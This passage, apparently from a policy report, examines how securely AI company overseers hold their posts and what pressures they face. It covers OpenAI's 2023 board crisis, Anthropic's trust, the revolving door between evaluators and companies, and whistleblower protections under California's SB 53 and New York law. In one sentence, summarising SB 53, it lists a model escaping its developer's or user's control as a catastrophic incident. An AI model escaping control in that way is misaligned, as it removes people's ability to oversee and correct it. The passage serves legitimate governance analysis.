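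Security of office is different from having no financial stake, since a trustee who owns no shares may still be easy to dismiss. It is also different from having the power to enforce decisions. A board that cannot be voted out may still have to back down if staff refuse to work for the chief executive it has chosen, as OpenAI's directors had to in November 2023.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit company. Investors in the company could not vote on who sat on the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that it had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

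On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors remained. McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, were independent directors and held no equity in OpenAI. The company made no such claim about the fourth, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

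The dismissal put money for OpenAI's staff at risk. According to Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, it cast doubt on a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion and was due to close as soon as the following month. The buyers, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more. If employees had been the only sellers, $1 billion would have averaged about $1.3 million for each of the roughly 770 staff.

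More than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered him a job. Thrive and other investors also pressed for his return. Sutskever signed the letter too, and publicly apologised for his part in dismissing Altman.

Altman returned as chief executive five days after losing the post. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. OpenAI announced that Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was going ahead again at the same price.

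The money can't fully explain the letter. Employees may have admired Altman, feared that the company would collapse, or resented a decision that nobody had properly explained. Toner later said that many were afraid of reprisals if they didn't support him. But signing carried little risk, because they could expect jobs at Microsoft, and they might have lost the sale if they had refused.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review article, argues that OpenAI protected its directors from shareholders but left them exposed to a more powerful group, which the article calls "superstakeholders". These are staff and suppliers who are very hard for an AI company to replace and who have a large share in its future profits.

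#### What the directors lacked

The independent directors may have found it easier to act because they had no shares to put at risk. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He might not have found a majority before three other directors left during 2023, so the delay isn't good evidence that his job or his money kept him quiet.

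OpenAI's directors were harder to remove than the outcome suggests. Under the company's bylaws, a majority of the board could remove any director without warning or a stated cause, so the directors had no security against one another. But neither the investors nor Altman, once he was off the board, could vote them out. Toner and McCauley left as part of a settlement. If a rule had forbidden their removal, they could have kept their seats, but nine-tenths of the staff were threatening to leave the company.

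Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later refused OpenAI's exit agreement, was already uneasy about the company before it lost its safety-minded directors. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that their loss "sort of sealed the deal". Rosie Campbell, who also worked on safety there, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Employees who agreed with Campbell would have had less reason to warn the board, even if they felt sure of keeping their jobs.

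#### The view that the directors defeated themselves

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board made interim chief executive, gave a different explanation in testimony reported by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She criticised the board for an opaque process that people couldn't trust. Altman learned of his dismissal minutes before it happened, and Microsoft had little notice. Within two days Murati was working to bring him back, and the board had replaced her. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she hadn't acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

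The directors could have told the staff more than they did. McCauley testified to lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises. Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. The New Yorker later described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board.

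If the directors had presented this evidence on the first day, fewer employees might have signed the letter. But that could have exposed the executives who had complained in confidence, and it wouldn't have saved the share sale. The directors' secrecy probably made their defeat quicker and more complete, but any decision to remove Altman would have been hard to sustain because the staff depended on him and on the sale.

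The testimony comes from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competitor of OpenAI. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whose account was right. The law firm that conducted OpenAI's own inquiry concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report, so the inquiry didn't settle the matter for the public either.

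### Later designs

#### Anthropic's trust

The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors have no financial stake in the company, but their terms last only one year. Serving trustees choose their successors after consulting Anthropic. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that short terms let trustees reassess one another often.

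Frequent reassessment also creates more opportunities to drop an outspoken trustee. Suppose that being outspoken gives a trustee a 10% chance of losing each yearly vote. To serve five years, she must win four votes, and her chance of losing at least one is 34%. With a single five-year term, it would be zero. The risk is smaller than if Anthropic's executives cast the votes, though the trustees must consider the executives' views on appointments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also suggests that people with one-year terms may never come to feel like the company's owners.

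Stockholders can also weaken the trust without removing anyone. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which it calls a "failsafe". The required majority rises as the trust gains power. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Amazon and Google, both large investors, reportedly held no voting shares in 2024, so they couldn't have contributed to that majority. But Mowshowitz believes the founders and employees together have enough votes.

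Anthropic can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and so can stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a dangerous but profitable plan. Overseers at Anthropic therefore face a greater risk of being sued for being too strict than for being too lax.

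The trust has not faced a crisis like OpenAI's. If its directors dismissed a popular chief executive, no investor could immediately vote them out, but employees with billions of dollars in shares could still threaten to leave.

#### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and that Kolter would not be a director of the for-profit company.

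This gives the committee outside support that the 2023 board lacked. The committee's power is also narrower than that board's, which may make its decisions easier to sustain. Employees who would resign over the dismissal of their chief executive may accept a six-week delay to a release. But the nonprofit's board appoints the committee, and after the reorganisation that board included Altman, and most of its members were also directors of the company.

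#### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook and Instagram, not on the dangers of AI. It is a useful comparison because Meta gave its members more security of office than Anthropic gave its trustees. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. A separate trust, which Meta set up with $130 million, pays them. That trust's trustees must consent before anyone ends a member's contract, and they may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling on a post.

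The members still depend partly on Meta, which chose the first trustees and supplies the money. Meta must follow their rulings on individual posts but not their advice on its policies. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but couldn't reverse them. The episode is mild evidence that secure members speak frankly, and stronger evidence that security doesn't give them control.

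| | OpenAI's independent directors, 2023 | Anthropic's trustees | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial position** | No equity | No stake in Anthropic | Paid by a trust that Meta funds |
| **How the role can end** | A majority of the board could remove a director without cause | Trustees vote on the seat every year | Trustees must consent, and may not remove a member for a ruling |
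| **How others can defeat a decision** | Staff could leave, and investors could withhold money | A supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers | Meta can ignore advice on policy |

### Officials whom the president can dismiss

American law long gave the heads of some agencies similar protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against AI companies that mislead consumers, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. The statute allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, after President Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner without giving such a reason.

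In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

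The president can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But on the same day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from such removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

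Congress could still make agencies harder for the president to control by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority to agree, before a commission acts. If the members came from both parties, a supermajority rule would give the minority some influence. But it would not stop the president from dismissing a commissioner who disagreed with him, and it could prevent the agency from acting at all.

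#### The democratic case for removal

Unelected regulators can fine companies and write rules that bind millions of people. If the president can dismiss these regulators, voters know whom to blame for bad decisions and can vote the president out. A commissioner whom nobody can remove does not answer to voters even indirectly. The Court quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest official to the president and from the president to the public.

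The Court also relied on Alexander Hamilton, who wanted permanent tenure for judges but thought executive officials should answer to the president. His two positions are compatible if a judge's task is to restrain those in power and an official's task is to carry out their policies. An AI regulator does some of both, since she may have to enforce the president's AI policy and also tell him that a model he wants to promote is dangerous.

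The Court argued that making an agency independent of the president often just makes it more subservient to Congress. Shepherd's research on judges supports the general point that officials who are independent of the president may depend on someone else, but it also suggests that officials whom the president can dismiss will tend to favor the president.

The democratic argument is weaker for officials who only investigate and report. Voters lose little control over policy if the president can't dismiss someone who measures how well a model can design a virus, because elected politicians still decide what to do about the results. The Court accepted in its ruling that an agency with no executive power might fall outside the president's power of removal, so Congress might be able to protect the head of a body that tested models and published the results but couldn't give orders to companies.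 No court has ruled on such a case.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general looks for waste, fraud and abuse inside a government department and reports to its head and to Congress. The president may remove an inspector general for any lawful reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. The publicity and delay are meant to discourage reprisals.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the eight, partly because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

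A mass dismissal is poor evidence of reprisal for particular findings. In 1981 President Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he had inherited, and he later rehired some. The dismissal of Paul Martin, inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, is more troubling. In February 2025 he warned in a published report that staff cuts and a spending freeze had badly weakened checks on $8.2 billion of aid. The White House dismissed him the next day without giving a reason. Whatever the motive, his successors could see that the law had done little to delay his dismissal.

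### Civil servants and government AI bodies

Most career employees of the US government have stronger legal protection than inspectors general. After a probationary period, usually one or two years, the government must give reasons linked to their conduct or performance before dismissing them, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In February 2026 the administration issued final rules for Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career employees whose work influences policy. It could dismiss these employees more easily, and they could not appeal to the board. It expected the category to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce.

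Supporters argue that career officials can otherwise obstruct a policy that voters have chosen. Critics fear that officials will hide unwelcome facts to keep their jobs. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the members of the appeals board at will, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision may also affect the tenure of ordinary civil servants.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the American body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff have the ordinary protections of their type of appointment and no special ones for candour about AI. New recruits have the least protection. In early 2025, when the centre was about a year old and still called the AI Safety Institute, the government dismissed thousands of probationary employees across its departments. That June the Commerce Secretary renamed the centre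 and redefined its task without a new law. A change like this can end the work an official was hired to do even if her job is secure.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Its civil servants can generally challenge an unfair dismissal after two years' service, a wait that will fall to six months in January 2027. Ministers can change the institute's priorities. Some staff are on fixed-term contracts, and a manager who disliked a finding could let a contract expire. British law treats this as a dismissal, so an employee with enough service can contest it.

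The staff of the EU's AI Office work for the European Commission. Its permanent officials have the strongest protection of the three groups. The Commission can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as serious misconduct or incompetence, and they can take a dispute to the EU's courts. But the Commission can move them to another post "in the interest of the service". Many of the technical specialists who assess AI models are contract agents with limited terms, so they often have less job security than the administrators above them.

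## The next job

Job security protects an overseer only in the post she already has. A contract agent at the EU's AI Office will need another job when her term ends. A permanent official there may want one too, and the companies they both regulate pay far more than the Commission does. The Commission can't easily dismiss the permanent official for a harsh report, but a company could hold the report against her if she applies for work there.

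Economists make two opposite predictions about how the hope of a future job affects an overseer. One is that future employers reward favours, or contacts inside the agency, so an official who wants to leave will be lenient. The other is that they reward expertise, which an official can best display by building strong cases, so the same ambition will make her stricter.

### Lawyers who became stricter

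The main evidence for the second prediction comes from *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), in which deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the chief executive personally. They didn't use victories because 93% of the cases ended in settlements.

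Lawyers who left for any kind of law firm won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but were otherwise no tougher. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

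Able lawyers might win bigger cases and also get better jobs, without changing their behaviour to impress anyone. deHaan and colleagues reply that the able lawyers who left for other firms should then have been tougher too, and they weren't. The researchers also found some signs of leniency. On certain measures, enforcement was weaker when future specialists worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts may have been worth more in those situations.

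The study covers only cases where the SEC had already filed charges. A lawyer could do a future employer a bigger favour by dropping an investigation, and the SEC doesn't disclose which investigations it drops. Michael Smallberg of the watchdog group POGO accepted the findings but doubted that one study could track every effect of the revolving door, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

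### Patent examiners who became more lenient

A US patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent, and usually corresponds with the law firm that filed the application. Many examiners later join such firms. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied just over a million applications. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners couldn't pick the good ones from firms they liked.

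Patent examiners who later moved to a law firm had granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to that firm than to others, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower estimate allows for differences between examiners and between firms. These patents also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that the examiners had accepted weaker inventions.

Patent examiners who later joined a firm had also been lenient towards nearby firms that never hired them. Even in the strictest comparison, they granted 5 percentage points more of the applications from other firms in the same postal district. Their leniency towards future employers was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Both results fit the idea that examiners were trying to please anyone who might offer them a job, rather than favouring their eventual employer for some other reason. Tabakovic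 and Wollmann stress that this doesn't require an explicit bargain, since a tacit understanding would produce the same results.

### Credit analysts who did both

Credit analysts sometimes go to work for a company whose debt they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared such analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before they moved, the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of other companies. The effect was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation.

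Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found evidence for both predictions among analysts at the rating agency Moody's. She linked 245 analysts to 24,406 ratings of complex securities from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so she could measure each analyst's accuracy. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. Better job prospects also seemed to make analysts try harder. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

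But an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deals was more likely to get a job at that bank. And in their last year at Moody's, the analysts who left became less accurate about their future employers' deals, according to ProMarket.

### Why the results differ

Accuracy gives an analyst a good reputation with every employer, but a favour impresses only the employer that receives it. An overseer can therefore be strict in general but lenient towards the company she hopes to join, and a study of averages could easily miss this leniency.

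It also matters whether the future employer benefits from leniency. When an SEC lawyer obtains high damages from a company, the law firms that might hire her lose nothing, and they may gain because frightened companies need good defence lawyers. A patent firm, however, benefits directly when an examiner approves its client's application, and it can identify the examiner from the cover sheet of the patent office's letters.

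Employers also have to see skill before they can reward it. A court case is public, and Moody's corrected its analysts' mistakes. Patent examiners' skill is harder to see because supervisors approve most of their decisions as a formality, and it can take years for later citations to show that a patent was weak.

AI evaluators are closer to the patent examiners on the first point, because the company that might hire them is the one they are judging. On the second point, they can show some kinds of skill but not others. An AI company has good reason to hire someone who discovers a hidden flaw in its model, but less reason to hire someone who concludes that its executives knew about the flaw and ignored it. If so, the hope of a job would make evaluators strict about models and lenient toward the people who run the company, though nobody has tested this.

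### The job market for AI overseers

The UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. OpenAI spent £2.3 million per British employee that year, including shares. That is about 16 times the top of the institute's range, though it covers all staff and not just technical ones. In the United States, most career government salaries are capped just below $200,000. Nonprofits can pay more than governments, but they can't offer shares.

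The patent examiners faced a much smaller pay gap. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000, and a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. If that gap affected examiners' decisions, the gap in AI could have a larger effect, although people who choose safety work may care less about money.

People move between AI companies and their overseers in both directions. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to the British institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had previously worked at the British institute, and Mikita Balesni, who had worked at Apollo Research, in October 2026. These moves show that a company job is a realistic prospect for an evaluator and that some evaluators who take one remain outspoken,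 but they don't show that anyone softened a finding.

#### One employer or several

An evaluator risks more by offending a company if few others could hire her. Suppose she would earn $2 million more over several years at an AI company than in her current job, and each company has a 30% chance of offering her a job. She then criticises one company, and it decides never to hire her.

| Companies that might hire her | Chance of at least one offer before | Chance afterwards | Average loss |
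|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30% | 0% | $600,000 |
| **2** | 51% | 30% | $420,000 |
| **5** | 83% | 76% | $144,000 |

With five possible employers, the criticism costs her about a quarter of what it would cost with only one. But this assumes that the other four don't care about her report. If they consider her a troublemaker and each becomes only 20% likely to hire her, her average loss rises to about $483,000. If they admire her work and each becomes 35% likely to hire her, it falls to about $21,000.

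A competitor may enjoy the report and want to hire its author, or worry that she would be just as blunt about its own models. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and company staff often belong to the same professional and social circles, so news of her conduct would travel quickly.

An AI evaluator who hopes to work for one company might also be too harsh on its competitors. *It's Showtime*, a paper on stock analysts' careers, cites research by Lourie on analysts who went to work for a company they had covered. In the year before they moved, they set higher price targets for that company than other analysts did and were more pessimistic about its competitors.

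An evaluator may not want her next job to be at an AI company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors pay for much of the research on AI's dangers. An evaluator who hopes for a career at the organisations these donors fund may have a reason to exaggerate a risk.

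### Waiting periods

Some waiting periods let a former official take a new job but restrict what she may do in it. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he couldn't represent the firm's clients before the SEC for a year. He could still advise the firm behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted.

Such a rule doesn't stop an official from going easy on a firm she wants to join. It may still reduce the temptation, because a law firm that can't use her contacts has more reason to hire her for her skill. The few signs of leniency among SEC lawyers appeared where contacts were likely to matter most.

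Other rules can block the job itself. American auditors must wait a year before running a client's finances. EU officials must tell the Commission about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The Commission can forbid the job if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests.

Restricting the jobs overseers can take next makes them harder to recruit. deHaan and colleagues expect that if the SEC stopped its lawyers from leaving for private-sector jobs, it would have to pay more or hire weaker lawyers. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think their results justify a ban, partly because the prospect of a better job may also make examiners work harder. Kempf argues that a ban covering only the organisations an analyst has recently rated would reduce effort less than a general ban.

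That compromise would help less in AI, where one evaluator may examine most of the leading companies within a year. A ban on joining any of them would cover nearly all the best-paid jobs in her field. Two years is also a long time to be away from systems that change every few months. An overseeing body could pay its former staff while they wait, but if ten people left each year and each received $200,000 a year for two years, this would cost $4 million a year.

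Kalkar and colleagues note that qualified evaluators often come from the companies, so waiting periods for people moving the other way, from a company to its overseer, would exclude many of the best candidates. The SEC study offers slight reassurance about such recruits. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come from private firms were neither consistently tougher nor more lenient than the others.

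If a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest that, as a compromise, former company staff could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, under a lead auditor with no ties to the company. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might merely lend credibility to the subcontractor's work. Requiring her to sign the findings would at least make her answerable for them.

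### Recusal

US law already requires federal officials to recuse themselves, or step aside, from matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. The restriction is a small burden because it lasts only as long as the negotiations and any resulting job offer. It also applies when the risk is greatest, since the credit analysts' judgment of future employers got worse shortly before they left.

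Recusal depends on overseers admitting that they are looking for work, which also reveals to their current employer that they may leave. Stock analysts were supposed to disclose in their reports when they were seeking a job with a company they covered. Lourie examined hundreds of reports by analysts who later joined a company they covered and found no disclosures, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*.

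The rule also starts too late to stop people from favouring firms they only hope to join. The patent examiners favoured firms that never hired them, and most had probably never discussed a job with those firms. A small AI institute may also have only one expert on a subject such as engineered viruses. If she has to step aside for three months while she negotiates a job, the institute may have to choose between a biased assessment from her and a poor one from someone else.

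### Higher pay and long fellowships

Higher pay would make leaving less attractive without forbidding it. OpenAI's average British salary is about £0.8 million. Matching it for 100 people who now earn £145,000 would cost about £65 million more a year, and they would still receive no shares. A government wouldn't need to close the whole gap, because some people will accept less money for public work. But a better-paid overseer has more to lose if she is dismissed, so a pay rise would work best with stronger protection of her current job.

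A long fellowship would delay an overseer's need to find her next job. If that need harms her judgment mainly in her final year, it would affect half of a two-year appointment but only an eighth of an eight-year one. The best candidates would be people who won't need a company job afterwards, such as researchers close to retirement or professors who can return to a university. Many younger specialists wouldn't commit to eight years, and those who did could lose touch with how the companies build their models. Embedding them in the companies would keep their knowledge current, but they would then work every day beside the people most able to offer them a job.

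## Legal protection and rewards for people who report

A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A safety researcher may become one if her managers ignore her ordinary reports and she goes to the board or a government agency. The law can help her in three ways. A ban on reprisals lets her sue if her employer punishes her for reporting. Income such as unemployment benefit or a grant supports her if she loses her job anyway. A reward pays her for information that leads to a penalty.

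In the model *V* > *p* × *L*, a ban lowers *p*, the chance of a reprisal, as long as the employer expects a court to enforce it. Compensation and income while out of work reduce *L*, the loss. A reward gives her something to gain, so she reports when

*V* + *q* × *R* > *p* × *L*

Here *q* is the chance of receiving an award and *R* is its size.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about the risks they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and the risks the signatories feared weren't yet illegal.

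The letter asked AI companies to make four promises. They would not use contracts or vested equity to stop people from criticising them over risks. They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. And they would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

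### What the law gives AI insiders

Since then California has passed a law for AI insiders, and European whistleblower rules have begun to cover AI. The table compares the main laws with a bill before the US Congress.

| | California Labor Code 1102.5 | California SB 53 | New York Labor Law 740 | EU Whistleblower Directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People covered** | Employees | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers | Current and former employees, individual contractors |
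| **Staff of outside evaluators** | No | No | Not against the AI company | Probably, if they work under a contract with the company | Not against the AI company |
| **What they may report** | Violations of law | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and serious dangers the company hasn't properly addressed |
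| **Main remedies** | Job back, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000 | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other laws | Job back, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages | Set by each member state | Job back, double back pay, damages |
| **Agreements that forbid reporting** | Employers may not adopt rules against reporting, with an exception for trade secrets | Developers may not make or enforce them | No specific clause | Cannot remove the right to report | Cannot remove the right to report |

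#### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations of law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation. According to the text published by FindLaw, the protection applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, so a company can't justify dismissing a safety evaluator for such a report by arguing that she was only doing her ordinary work.

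Section 1102.5 does not protect people who report a danger that breaks no law. Suppose tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, a tester who told the government would have no protection under the section unless the release was illegal.

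SB 53 has partly filled this gap since January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, not counting falls in share prices.

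The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a person directs the model to attack a hospital network, the danger falls outside the definition, no matter how many patients might die.

SB 53 makes it easier for employees to prove retaliation, the question left unresolved in the dismissals at OpenAI. An employee must show that her report probably contributed to the reprisal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees who broke a confidentiality rule, only the company had records of those who had stayed quiet and kept their jobs. Under SB 53, it would have a strong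 reason to produce those records. A court can also intervene before the case ends, and must consider whether the reprisal would frighten the employee's colleagues.

SB 53 protects covered employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate. It would not protect a researcher who gave the same warning to a newspaper or to METR, so it may not have helped Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI concerned his messages to METR.

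Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report, and each quarter it must share reports with its directors, except any director the report accuses. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, since few people have access to the channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but the ban on reprisals protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and dismissed her.

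The penalty for a reprisal is small. Under section 1102.5, an employer may have to pay the employee up to $10,000. The average Anthropic employee had more than a thousand times that amount in unvested stock on the first day of trading. An employer may also have to restore the employee's job and benefits, according to a notice from California State University, San Bernardino. But SB 53 doesn't mention damages to compensate her or punish the company, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* expects this to cause more litigation.

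#### Does SB 53 cover too few people?

Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and company officers. In September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed the bill, amendments limited the new protection to covered employees. San Francisco Public Press reported that this excluded thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

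Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that if protection were wider, more people might use it unfairly against companies. He also took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a bold step because it protected reports about safety practices that may break no law. The newspaper answered that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports, and covered contractors too.

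The critics are right about contractors, but SB 53 still gives some protection to employees outside its definition of a covered employee. Large developers must now follow their published safety frameworks and may not make materially false statements about them. Breaking either rule is illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. For example, it protects a marketing employee who reports that the company skipped a safety test its framework promised. She would not be protected if the framework had never promised the test, no matter how dangerous the model was.

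It is also unclear how few employees are "covered". LawAI points out that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A court may have to decide. The uncertainty may keep people quiet, since an employee has to choose whether to speak before she knows whether she is covered.

As written, SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before it causes harm, although San Francisco Public Press, which also compared it with other laws, concluded otherwise. Covered employees need only reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that may happen later. Most types of critical safety incident do require harm, but they determine who is a covered employee, not what they may report.

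The threshold of 50 people is harder to defend. Gantt, a Harvard law student, gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot is contributing to psychotic episodes in its users. This harm would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, because it happens to one user at a time. Other critics think the law goes too far. *More on SB 53*, an essay on the blog Out of Control, argues that California already protected whistleblowers well and that the new provisions have serious side effects.

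#### New York

New York's general law covers former employees and individual contractors, and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the employer has broken no law. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. It also forbids employers from harming a former employee's chances of future work, which matters in an industry where a few companies offer most of the best-paid jobs.

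Before contacting the authorities, a worker must normally try to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. But the employer then learns who is likely to report it. The worker can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act.

New York's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 without whistleblower protections of its own (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Its sponsor, Alex Bores, dropped them because the state's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices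 through a website that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

#### The European Union

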